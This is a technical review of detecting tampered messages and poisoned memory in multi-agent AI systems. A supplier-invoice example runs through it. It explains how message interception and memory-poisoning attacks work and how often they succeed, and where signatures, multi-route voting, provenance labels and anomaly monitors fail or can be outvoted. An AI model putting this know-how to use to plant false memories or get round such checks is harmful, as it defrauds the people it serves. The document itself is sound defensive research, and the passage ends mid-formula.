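# Detecting Tampering with Messages and Memory in AI Agent Systems: Metrics, Alert Thresholds and False Alarms

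## How agent systems communicate, remember and act, and how detectors are judged

Tamper detection in AI agent systems means using a system's records to work out whether somebody has changed the messages its agents send one another or the information they have stored. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps and can call tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. It also keeps state from one turn to the next and can change its surroundings (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). Filtering inputs and outputs is enough for a plain chatbot, which only takes in and returns text, but an agent may act on something it read weeks earlier, which a filter on today's input will not catch.

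In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and exchange messages. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a brief for each subagent, and a merger combines their proposals into one action. Each agent works with a shorter text and is easier to specialise and audit. But the user's requirements pass through several model-written messages before the system acts, any of which can omit or alter a requirement.

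Agents also need memory, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. Before a session (one run at one task), software searches a long-term store and places the results in front of the new request. After the agent finishes its work, the memory system writes new entries from the record of the session, often rewriting or merging them.

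### A false account number, followed along two routes

A company might handle supplier invoices with three agents. A reader agent opens incoming documents and extracts the details, a purchasing agent matches each invoice to an order and approves it, and a payment agent calls the bank-transfer tool. All three share one memory, which includes a paper supplier's bank account number, ending in 4471. An attacker wants the company to pay an account ending in 9038 instead.

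On the message route, the attacker controls a relay between the purchasing agent and the payment agent. The purchasing agent sends an approval with account 4471. The attacker changes the account to 9038, and the payment agent makes the transfer. If the system logs messages at both ends, the two logged copies will have different account numbers. The attack does not involve shared memory unless the payment agent later saves the account number there.

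On the memory route, the attacker plants a false entry in memory without altering any message. They send a letter saying that the supplier's bank details have changed, and the reader agent saves this as a fact about the supplier. Six weeks later, a genuine invoice arrives. The payment agent searches the memory for the supplier's account, finds the entry with 9038, and pays that account.

| Where to look | Message route | Memory route |
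|---|---|---|
| Message log | Sent and received copies differ | Copies match |
| Memory write | None, or a later copy of the false number | New entry whose source is the attacker's letter |
| Retrieval | Correct entry, or no search at all | False entry among the results |
| Tool call | Transfer to an unfamiliar account | Transfer to an unfamiliar account |

Only the tool call leaves a trace on both routes, and by then the money is about to go.

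### Message tampering and memory poisoning

Message tampering is changing, dropping, delaying or replaying a message between sender and receiver. Replaying an old approval could make the payment agent pay the same invoice twice, even though the text is unchanged. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the interception of messages between agents its current name, Agent-in-the-Middle. Their attacker can read and manipulate messages sent to one victim agent but has no access to anything else, including other agents, databases and tools.

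That was enough to succeed in more than 40% of attempts in every setting they tried, across two agent frameworks and four ways of connecting the agents. Getting a system to add an unwanted function to a program worked in 73% to 98% of cases. Getting it to give a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question was harder, with a low of 40.7%, and He and colleagues suggest that the other agents notice a changed answer more easily. Swapping an account number would probably be one of the easier attacks, since the payment agent may have no other copy to compare it with. The agents in these tests ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so the exact rates matter less than how little access the attacker needed.

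*MIRROR* (2026), which proposes sending message fingerprints over several routes, describes the communication layer as largely unprotected. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, supports signatures on the cards agents use to introduce themselves, but Chen and colleagues note in *Signed but Not Safe* that it defines no integrity fields for the messages themselves.

Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into an agent's stored memory so that it influences the agent's later behaviour. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from the security community OWASP, lists memory and context poisoning as a separate risk from insecure communication between agents.

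*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses an example similar to the paper supplier. A supplier's onboarding PDF contains a temporary payment instruction, the agent saves it without the expiry date, and an invoice later goes to an obsolete account. The study followed 310 such cases through 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. On average, the memory system accepted a write in 91.1% of cases, and the malicious content was present in the store in 84.2%. The agent later recalled it in 76.1% of cases, it influenced a decision in 53.7%, and the attack went all the way to the harmful consequence in 50.3%. A detector at the write stage therefore has to check many entries that will never do damage. A detector at the tool call has to check only about half of the original attempts, but it has almost no time left to act.

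The benchmark follows each write with a task in which the entry would naturally come up, so these percentages do not estimate how often poisoning succeeds in ordinary use. In MemoryDojo, agents went on to do a series of ordinary tasks. Yang and colleagues found that, before they optimised the malicious text, retrieving the poisoned content led to the attacker's goal only about a quarter of the time in four of five memory systems, and less often in the fifth. Optimising the text raised the share in all five.

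### What tampering is easily confused with

Prompt injection places instructions in text that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. David Kasabji, a threat-intelligence specialist interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), says the effect of an injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a planted memory can steer the assistant weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. The letter about changed bank details could do either or both. It is prompt injection if it makes the payment agent send today's payment to 9038, and memory poisoning if it leaves an entry in the agent's memory.

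This difference matters for measurement because a test that covers only the first session can miss most of the harm. Yang and colleagues found that an agent using the A-MEM memory system carried out the attacker's goal in 25.3% of the sessions in which it first read the malicious text. It did so in at least one later session in 45.7% of runs.

A compromised agent is a different problem from a tampered message. Suppose the attacker misleads the purchasing agent into writing 9038 in the approval. The agent signs the approval with its own valid key and the message arrives unchanged, so there is no tampering in transit for a check to detect. *MIRROR* explicitly excludes this case from what its method protects against.

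Agents also make ordinary errors; for example, the reader agent may misread a digit. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) list the usual causes, including fabricated content, early instructions that drop out of a long context, and irrelevant results from a memory search. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen and colleagues distinguish loss, where a requirement disappears without an adversary, from tampering, where somebody changes it on purpose. Both end in a decision that breaks the user's instructions. With no attacker present, two of the models they tested made such decisions in 2.8% to 16.7% of runs, depending on the model and the handoff format. A monitor that looks only at the outcome would have to distinguish tampering from these ordinary failures.

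Explicit, checkable requirements help against loss, while integrity protection helps against tampering. Signing a list that was already incomplete does not restore the missing items.

### How content gets into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, classify how agents write to long-term memory. They distinguish direct writes, where an instruction specifies the content, from inferred writes, where the model selects what to keep. Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 poisoning cases and 2,997 benign ones.

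| Write channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to save something | The request itself | Direct |
| System prompt | Incoming content that seems to fit a standing rule, such as "save relevant information" | The model's reading of the rule | Inferred |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary of what happened | Inferred |
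| Experience to procedure | A finished task that looks reusable | The model's judgement of which steps to keep | Inferred |

The false account number could enter through any of these channels. The letter might include a request to save the new details, or present them so plainly that the reader agent saves them as useful. The details might also be included in a summary of the day's mail, or become a step in a saved procedure for paying this supplier.

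Dash and colleagues also sort attacks into six classes by the vulnerability each exploits, and label each class by how strong a signal it leaves in the text. Three classes leave a strong signal, meaning a pattern that a classifier could find in the raw input: explicit commands, commands that wait for a condition, and repetition that makes a claim look important in a summary. The other three leave a weak signal and read like legitimate content: plausible facts, invented records of past success, and harmful steps inside a reusable procedure. A bare statement that a supplier has changed banks leaves a weak signal. PromptArmor, the best of the four prompt-injection defences they tested, flagged 84.4% of strong-signal attacks and 42.5% of weak-signal ones.

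Agent design made a large difference. Malicious content reached memory in 34.3% of cases on the agent OpenClaw and 66.7% on the agent Hermes. Once written, it influenced a later session in 17.4% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.7% on Hermes. Hermes writes to memory more freely and loads its saved memory at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves an entry only when the agent calls a search tool. Both agents ran on the same language model, so the rates may differ with other models.

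Dash et al. and Yang et al. both report a "retrieval success rate", but the two numbers are not comparable. In MPBench, it is the share of successfully written entries that affect the agent's later response. In MemoryDojo, it is the share of later sessions in which the search returns any poisoned content, whatever the agent then does with it.

### Embeddings and retrieval

Many memory systems find entries by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. In the MemSecBench case study, a system called Mem0 stored each entry with an embedding of 1,536 numbers.

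The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squares. The result is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Suppose each embedding has three numbers, and the payment agent's query about the paper supplier's account is (2, 1, 0). The memory holds the true account as (1, 1, 0), the false account as (3, 1, 0) and a note about the canteen as (0, 1, 3). Their similarities to the query are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.14. Top-k retrieval returns the k entries with the highest similarity. With k = 1, the payment agent gets only the false account. With k = 2, it gets both accounts and has to choose between them.

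Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in content, not whether they are true. Two sentences that differ only in the last digits of an account number will usually have nearly identical embeddings, so any detector that relies on embeddings alone may miss this kind of change.

Harmless entries can also take up the k places and keep poisoned ones from being retrieved. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the share of later sessions that retrieved poisoned content fell from 55.7% to 7.9% in a system called Letta. In another system, Memora, the share was still 44.2%. Malicious text can also be in the store without being retrieved. In one run the researchers inspected, a third system, Graphiti, stored the malicious text word for word, but its search returned extracted facts that left the text out. An audit of the store and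 a check on retrieved entries can therefore give different results for the same memory without either being wrong.

### Exact checks and anomaly scores

An integrity check tests exactly whether data has changed or whether it came from an authorised writer, usually with a cryptographic hash or signature. On the message route, it compares what the purchasing agent sent with what the payment agent received, and it fails if even one digit has changed. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) reports that such a check, tested on agents that exchange internal model data instead of text, accepted all 774 honest transmissions and rejected all 295 tampered ones. An integrity check offers no protection when a compromised sender signs malicious data.

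An exact check can still block harmless messages. If a harmless relay reformats a signed message, the signature no longer matches and the check fails because the bytes have changed. On the memory route, a check can confirm that the reader agent wrote the entry and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the entry is true. Provenance, the record of who or what produced a piece of data, when and from which source, is more useful there. It would show that the only source for the new account number is a letter from outside the company.

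Statistical metrics instead start from a baseline, the record of normal behaviour, and compute an anomaly score, a measure of how far an observation lies from that baseline. The system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A fraudulent transfer to an account the company has never paid before would score high, but so would the first transfer after the supplier really did change banks. If both transfers have the same score, no threshold can separate them. An LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether a message or memory entry is malicious, may return a verdict instead of a score, but it also misses malicious content and flags harmless content, so it needs the same kind of evaluation.

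### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 messages, of which an attacker has tampered with 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also known as recall or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 80 / 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags: 45 / 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks: 80 / 125, or 64%. The F1 score combines precision and detection rate in one number, their harmonic mean:

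F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases the detector gets right, is 93.5% here, but a detector that never raised an alert would still score 90%.

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. In tests by Dash and colleagues, a defence called DataFilter flagged 23.0% of memory-poisoning attacks and 53.3% of benign inputs, so an input it flagged was less likely to be an attack than one it didn't.

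Precision and F1 also depend on attack prevalence, the share of cases that are attacks (10% in the table). Precision falls as attacks become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a collection in which 144 of 165 runs were failures, and warns that these values overstate what a real system would achieve.

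A false-positive rate also needs a stated unit, such as per tool output or per task. If errors are independent, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate per tool output will flag at least one output in about 18% of tasks that have 20 outputs and no tampering.

All the figures in the table are for one threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the detection rate and the false-positive rate or leaves them unchanged. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random innocent case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every attack scores higher than every innocent case.

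Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different numbers of tampered messages at the same false-positive rate. Suppose each detector scores 10 tampered messages and 20 innocent ones. Detector A gives its highest scores to two innocent messages, followed by the 10 tampered ones and then the other 18 innocent ones. Each tampered message outscores 18 of the 20 innocent messages, so the AUROC is 0.90. Detector B ranks nine tampered messages at the top and the tenth at the very bottom. Nine tampered messages outscore every innocent message and one outscores none, so the AUROC is again 0.90. If the company tolerates a false-positive rate of at most 5%, or one innocent message in 20, Detector B catches nine of the 10 tampered messages, while Detector A catches none because any threshold low enough to flag its first tampered message also flags two innocent ones.

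Published results show the same gap on a smaller scale. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that use both a language model's internal activations and its observable behaviour. On one test set, the combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.957, but at the threshold meant to keep the false positive rate within 5%, it detected 64.2% of the cases it should have caught. Allowing 10% raised detection to 74.2%, still below the 80% the study had required in advance.

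*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate alongside AUROC, because a deployed detector screens far more benign tool outputs than injected ones. It sets the threshold for that false-positive rate on the same benign examples it uses for the evaluation, which favours the detectors. A company has to set its threshold before the messages arrive, so the detector may miss its target rate on them. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a neural network with an AUROC of 0.936 detected 68.2% of attacks in the test data, at a threshold chosen to detect 80%.

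## Checking whether messages and memory entries have been altered

Most exact checks start from a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing even one character gives a digest that looks unrelated. If a relay changes the account in the purchasing agent's approval from 4471 to 9038, a receiver who knows the original digest will notice that the altered message's digest doesn't match.

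The receiver has to get that digest from somewhere the attacker cannot change it. If the digest travels with the message, an attacker can change the account number, compute a new digest for the altered message and send both, because anyone can compute SHA-256. The payment agent then hashes the message it received, gets the same digest and accepts the message. A digest sent this way catches accidental corruption but not tampering.

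### Keys, sequence numbers and chained logs

A keyed authentication code, such as the standard HMAC, adds a secret key to the calculation. An attacker without the key cannot compute a valid code for the message with account 9038, so checking the code reveals any change made without the key. But anyone with the key can produce a valid code, so if all three invoice agents share one key, a valid code does not show which of them wrote the message.

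With a digital signature, the sender signs a message with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The check also detects messages that one agent writes in another's name. Chen and colleagues ran their handoff experiments with a single HMAC key and later reran the checks with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. Both methods gave the same result for each of the 832 stored requirement lists. The signature check also rejected all 900 copies with one changed byte and all 600 signed with another agent's key. These results follow from the cryptography, so they mainly confirm that the software works.

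When a relay altered the list of requirements, agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B made a decision that broke the user's instructions in 79.2% of runs with an unsigned list and in none with a signed one. In 97.9% of the signed runs, though, the system refused to act, and the rest failed for other reasons. The company's money would be safe, but the supplier would have to wait until somebody sent the approval again.

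An attacker can resend a genuine signed message, and its signature will still be valid. To expose such replays, the sender includes a sequence number in each message. A payment agent that has already processed approval 42 rejects a second approval 42, and if 44 arrives right after 42, then 43 is missing or late. A timestamp helps to expose long delays. The signature must cover both the sequence number and the timestamp, or an attacker could change them undetected.

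Sender and receiver also have to agree on the exact bytes. Two JSON records can list the same fields in different orders and mean the same thing, but their hashes will differ. Canonicalisation avoids this by putting each record into one standard form before anyone hashes or signs it.

A hash-chained log protects records after the event. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, each row of the log contains a sequence number i, the previous row's hash and its own hash:

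hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, contentᵢ).

If somebody edits row 212, its content no longer matches its stored hash. If they also recompute that hash, it no longer matches the copy stored in row 213. A verifier recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break, which may be a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash or altered content. Somebody with enough access could rewrite the entire table and recompute every hash. To detect this, the operator has to regularly copy the latest hash to a place that person cannot edit.

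Hash chaining cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system, explicitly does not guarantee that its logs are complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's log. A hash chain kept by the software running the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

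### Gateways that decrypt the traffic

TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, encrypts data and detects changes to it between the two ends of a connection. If agents communicate through a gateway, one connection runs from the sender to the gateway and another from the gateway to the receiver. The gateway decrypts each message, reads where it should go and encrypts it again. While the message is decrypted, the gateway can change its contents, such as an account number. Neither TLS connection will report an error, because the change happens outside both of them. Chen and colleagues point out that mutual TLS, in which both ends prove their identity with certificates, has the same limit because its protection also ends at each hop.

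Relays with this kind of access are common between agents and the language models they run on. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers. Of the 25 applications to which a custom relay was applicable, 23 let users supply their own credentials or address. They also cite a study of 428 routers sold on public markets, nine of which injected code into the models' responses.

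The remedy is to sign each response at its origin and verify the signature at its destination. Because harmless reformatting would break a signature over the whole response, Luo and colleagues have the model provider sign only the fields the agent will execute, such as a tool's name and arguments, in a form that survives reformatting. A small program beside the agent verifies the signature before the agent acts, and treats a missing signature as a failure. In their tests, the scheme rejected every tampered response and no legitimate ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. Detectors that looked for malicious content had a detection rate of only 30% on coding tasks. The scheme works only if model providers agree to sign their responses.

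### Comparing copies from several routes

*MIRROR* offers a check for systems whose operators cannot easily manage signing keys. It works as follows:

1. The sender fixes the message as one exact string of bytes and computes its SHA-256 digest.
2. It chooses an odd number of routes, k = 2t + 1. A route might be a separate gateway, message broker or network path.
3. It sends the full message and digest over t + 1 routes, and the digest alone over the other t.
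4. The receiver counts the digests and accepts the message only if more than k/2 routes delivered the same one.
5. It then takes the message from any full copy that matches the winning digest.

A route that delivers nothing in time still counts towards k, so an attacker cannot lower the number of votes required by blocking routes. The hash has no key, so an attacker can make the message and digest match on every route they control, and all the protection comes from the honest majority of routes. Sending full copies over t + 1 routes ensures that at least one copy takes an honest route even if the attacker controls t of them.

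With k = 5 routes, t is 2. Three routes carry the full approval, the other two carry only a digest, and the payment agent needs three matching digests.

| What happens | Digests for 4471 | Digests for 9038 | No digest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker alters two routes | 3 | 2 | 0 | Accepts 4471 |
| Attacker alters two routes and an honest one fails | 2 | 2 | 1 | Rejects the message |
| Attacker alters three routes in the same way | 2 | 3 | 0 | Accepts 9038 |

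Only two routes carry digests alone, so in the last case at least one altered route carries a full copy. The payment agent therefore receives a complete false approval that passes the check. MIRROR flags routes that disagree with the majority, so here it flags the two honest ones.

The number of routes matters less than who controls them. If all five run through one provider, a single break-in can alter every copy, so no provider may carry a majority of the routes. Splitting them 2, 2 and 1 among three providers protects against the compromise of any one provider, but a 3, 1, 1 split does not. The same rule applies to regions and administrative domains. A company may also have dependencies it does not know about, for example if two of its providers resell the same underlying network.

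In tests with five routes, attackers never succeeded when they controlled one or two routes and always succeeded when they controlled three or more. This matches the vote count, so it shows that the software follows the design. Because all the test routes were parallel requests to one shared backend, the tests do not show whether real routes fail independently, or how often separate honest routes would fail or disagree.

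An honest route that times out looks the same as one an attacker has blocked. The test software retired routes that disagreed with the majority, so in a real deployment ordinary network faults could gradually cause it to retire healthy routes. Faults and attacks also use up the same safety margin, as the second row of the table shows. Retiring a route only when it reports the same wrong digest as another might be safer, but this is untested.

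The study also tested an LLM judge that read the messages. The judge reduced attack success to nearly zero on two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL. On AutoGen it blocked no benign outputs. On CAMEL it blocked 10.2% of them on multiple-choice questions, and 40.9% and 44.2% on two sets of programming tasks. A false-positive rate measured on one framework could therefore be badly wrong for another. In a separate test on MetaGPT, a third framework, the judge used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system and stopped only some of the attacks. MIRROR used no extra tokens, though it has to send each message several times.

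Chen and colleagues also compared a language model with exact code, but used both to check the final decision against the user's requirements. Of the 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the code caught 78.7% and the language model caught 59.0%. The code also raised fewer false alarms. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, there were only four such decisions, too few for a useful comparison.

Signatures give a stronger guarantee than MIRROR because they expose a change even if the message takes only one route. The MIRROR study recommends signatures where an organisation already has a system for managing keys.

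### Signing memory entries

The same methods can protect stored memories. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) uses a trusted server to attach an HMAC to every legitimate write, covering the content, session and time. When the agent searches its memory, the system discards any entry without a valid HMAC. This detects entries inserted directly into the database, as well as later edits. In tests on 15 company knowledge bases, it reduced the success rate of unsigned insertions from 93–100% to 0%. A drawback is that replacing the secret key invalidates all older memories.

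Codes on individual entries do not reveal that an entry has been deleted, because the remaining entries still verify. Detecting deletions requires a log of the whole store. Protecting memory also does not protect other inputs. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a memory filter that drops every unsigned record, but false content presented as a tool result does not pass through that filter.

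Valid authentication codes also don't protect against the letter about the supplier's new bank details, because the reader agent has permission to save what it reads. To guard against this, the payment agent needs to see where the entry came from.

### Source labels that survive summarising

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends storing each memory with the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed that evidence, its confidence, and later updates. These details are easy to lose when an agent summarises several entries. According to another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), provenance is usually lost first.

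Ordinary programming mistakes sometimes alter memory entries. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports a bug in its software, which rebuilt the metadata of merged entries from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of sources supporting an entry. The developers now run an automatic test to check that these details survive.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) attaches a signature and a record of ancestry to each memory entry. Each entry lists its writer, its trust level and its parents, which are the earlier entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each parent has a weight from 0 to 1 that estimates how much it influenced the new entry. The writer signs all of this with Ed25519, so changing a label invalidates the signature.

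A log stores a hash of every entry in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. This lets a verifier confirm that an entry belongs to the log without seeing the whole log. Deleting an entry adds a signed marker and leaves the original record in the log.

The trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content, with two levels in between for entries the agent has derived from others. A new entry c takes the least trusted level among the parents that influenced it strongly:

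trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ,

where w(p, c) is the parent's weight and τ is a threshold. Suppose the reader agent summarises the day's mail with two entries in its context. The letter has trust level 3 and weight 0.9, and the supplier's approved record has level 0 and weight 0.4. If τ is 0.3, both parents count, and the summary gets level 3. The payment agent can still use the summary to answer a question about the mail. If it tries to use the new account number in a transfer, a check before the tool call refuses.

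The simplest way to set the weights is to give every parent a weight of 1. This keeps the external label whenever the system has recorded the parent, but also puts it on entries that the letter barely influenced. A second language model can estimate each weight instead, but the label may then disappear after several rounds of summarising. Ouyang and Hou simulated such a model, which gave the first step a weight of 0.9 and multiplied it by 0.7 at each further step. The weights over five steps are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22, and all must exceed τ for the label to reach the final entry.

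| Threshold τ | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 0.30 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| 0.50 | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| 0.90 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

MemLineage treats an entry as fully trusted if no parent exceeds the threshold. A higher threshold therefore gives weaker protection, and a threshold that works for a single summary may be too high for a summary of summaries. MemLineage also treats an entry as fully trusted if the system fails to record its parent.

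Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage against three scripted attacks, and it stopped all three. Checking only signatures and the log, without looking at parent entries, stopped just the attack in which an unregistered writer planted entries. It missed the attack in which the agent saved poisoned content under its own key and the one in which the agent summarised a poisoned source.

Another test closely resembles the case of the supplier's letter. In the first session, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document and saved the summary under the user's key. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email that the document had prompted. When only signatures were checked, the summary appeared to be a trusted entry with no parents, and the email went out. MemLineage blocked the email because it had recorded that the summary came from the document.

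These tests used fixed scripts, including a scripted judge, so they show how the mechanism behaves but not how often it would work in practice. When the two-session test was repeated with real models and no defence, gpt-5.3-codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and gpt-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20%). Neither model did so with MemLineage, but the samples are small. For gpt-5.3-codex with MemLineage, the 95% confidence interval includes rates of up to 16%.

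All four harmless workflows in the scripted tests went through. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parents. This closed the gap left by missing parents but blocked one of the four workflows, in which the user had directly saved a legitimate instruction to send an email, so the memory had no parent to record.

Checking where each argument of a tool call came from also helps. Ouyang and Hou tried 13 legitimate actions in which the agent had both trusted and untrusted material in its context. Under a rule that refused whenever untrusted material was present, the agent completed none of them. Checking individual arguments let it complete nine and blocked the attacker's values in all 13. The payment agent could likewise accept account numbers only from the approved supplier register, even if the letter is also in its context.

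Labels can also help after an attack. *LMLineage* (2026) estimates how much of each sentence came from each source. For one sentence in a recorded session, the estimate was 72% from the user's prompt and 28% from the model itself. In a demonstration, an investigator traced a destructive command to a poisoned fragment of a web page.

### Watermarks in stored memories

After a break-in, an investigator may have only a copy of the memory store, with no trustworthy logs. The attacker may have rewritten or removed the source labels. *MemMark* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to use the way the memory system organises memories to hold hidden evidence of who wrote them.

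A memory system often has several equally good ways to save a fact. It could write "the supplier prefers email" or "the supplier likes to receive email", and link the fact to either of two related notes. MemMark has the model list several acceptable options and give each a weight. A secret key then determines which option the system takes, in a way that follows those weights on average. Anyone with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the choices match. The system also saves a hash of each decision and signs a summary of each session. The data needed to repeat the check is kept in the memory store.

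In tests on an untouched copy of the store, the correct key recovered all 40 bits of a hidden identifier, while a wrong key recovered 15%. When the agents answered questions from memory, their F1 score, which here compares the words of an answer with those of the reference answer, stayed at 99.6% of its usual level on average.

The researchers then altered the memories at three strengths. Edits caused hash mismatches, and on the memory system A-MEM the average share of the identifier they could recover fell from about 90% at the lowest strength to 47% at the highest. Adding false entries also caused hash mismatches, but left 72.5% of the identifier recoverable at the highest strength. Deletions showed up as missing records, and the remaining records still gave the full identifier. Results varied by model, and for one model and one kind of edit, recovery at the highest strength was 35%, no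 better than with a wrong key.

Ordinary maintenance can cause the same signals as tampering. Merging old memories changes their hashes, and removing duplicates leaves records missing. Zhang and colleagues leave distinguishing maintenance from tampering to future work. The watermark, like a signature, identifies only the writer.

### When an authorised agent writes the poison

A deceived agent, like the reader agent with its letter, stores a false memory through its own correctly signed write. According to its documentation, *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations, guarantees that an agent reads back what it wrote, but explicitly excludes writes by a trusted agent that has been deceived.

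Chen and colleagues measured the same problem in messages. They added one adversarial line before the orchestrator extracted the user's requirements and signed the list. The share of runs ending in a decision that broke the instructions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. All these bad decisions followed from lists that were already wrong when the system signed them. All 129 signed lists in this test passed the signature check. Extra checks before signing stopped all these attacks but also refused 11.1% to 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

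One response is to limit how much any single memory can influence an answer. Sharma retrieves a larger set of signed entries, picks a few at random, and asks the model for an answer. After repeating this several times, the system takes the majority verdict. Suppose one of 20 retrieved entries is poisoned and each run uses five of them. The poisoned entry appears in a given run with a probability of 5/20, or 25%. Even if it always misleads the model when it appears, the chance that it does so in at least three of five runs is

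10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. With only 11 entries to choose from, the limit rises to 41.5%, and the observed rate was 37.8%. Sharma also tested an attack in which the agent itself wrote the poisoned entries during normal use. Signing and voting together reduced its success from 65.3% to 5.3%. With both defenses, the agent answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 90% for signing alone, and each question required several model calls. The method also needs enough legitimate entries on the same subject, because voting cannot reject a false account that is the only answer in memory.

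Another approach is to get evidence from outside the agent. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, routes tool calls through a separate service that signs a record of what happened. No agent holds a signing key, so an agent cannot certify its own claim that it made a refund or completed a check.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, apply this idea to false memories claiming that a safety step has already taken place. A note might say that somebody has confirmed the supplier's new account, which could persuade the payment agent to skip the confirmation. The trusted code that carries out these steps keeps its own log, where each record has the code

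mᵢ = HMAC_key(action, subject, step number, mᵢ₋₁).

Before the agent skips a step, the system verifies the chain and looks for a record that matches both the action and the subject. If it finds none, the agent has to carry out the step.

In the tests, the attacker controlled a plugin with permission to write to memory, so the false notes could carry valid signatures. Without a defence, reworded notes made GPT-4o skip the safety step in 295 of 300 trials. With the execution log, they did so in none. The log also never blocked a legitimate skip in nine combinations of model and task, which follows from the design because every legitimate skip in the test had a real record to support it.

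The execution log protects only the decisions that developers have connected to it. If the company requires and records confirmation of account changes, the log could show that nobody confirmed the supplier's new account, but not whether 9038 is the right number. For factual claims like this, Dash and colleagues suggest using each memory's recorded source to quarantine memories from untrusted sources or give them less weight. A system can also score an entry's content before saving it.

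## Detecting abnormal communication between agents

A message with a valid signature can still carry an attacker's content if the attacker deceived the agent that wrote it. In many systems, agents do not sign their messages. In either case, a company can record how its agents normally communicate and look for departures from that baseline. A departure is weaker evidence of tampering than a failed integrity check, because agents change their behaviour for many reasons unrelated to an attack.

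### Counting messages, links and delays

A program can extract the simplest features from the message log without interpreting the messages. These features are which agent wrote to which, how often and at what length, and how quickly and in what order the messages arrived. In the invoice system, the reader agent writes to the purchasing agent, which writes to the payment agent.

| Feature | Tampering that could change it | Harmless event with the same effect |
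|---|---|---|
| Messages per hour | Dropped or replayed approvals | More invoices at the end of the month |
| Message length | Text added to an approval | An invoice with many items |
| Delivery time | An approval held back at a relay | A busy network |
| Links between agents | A message to the payment agent from an agent that has never written to it | A new agent joining the system |
| Order of messages | A replayed approval with no invoice before it | Two invoices processed at the same time |

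For features measured in numbers, a common anomaly score is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ,

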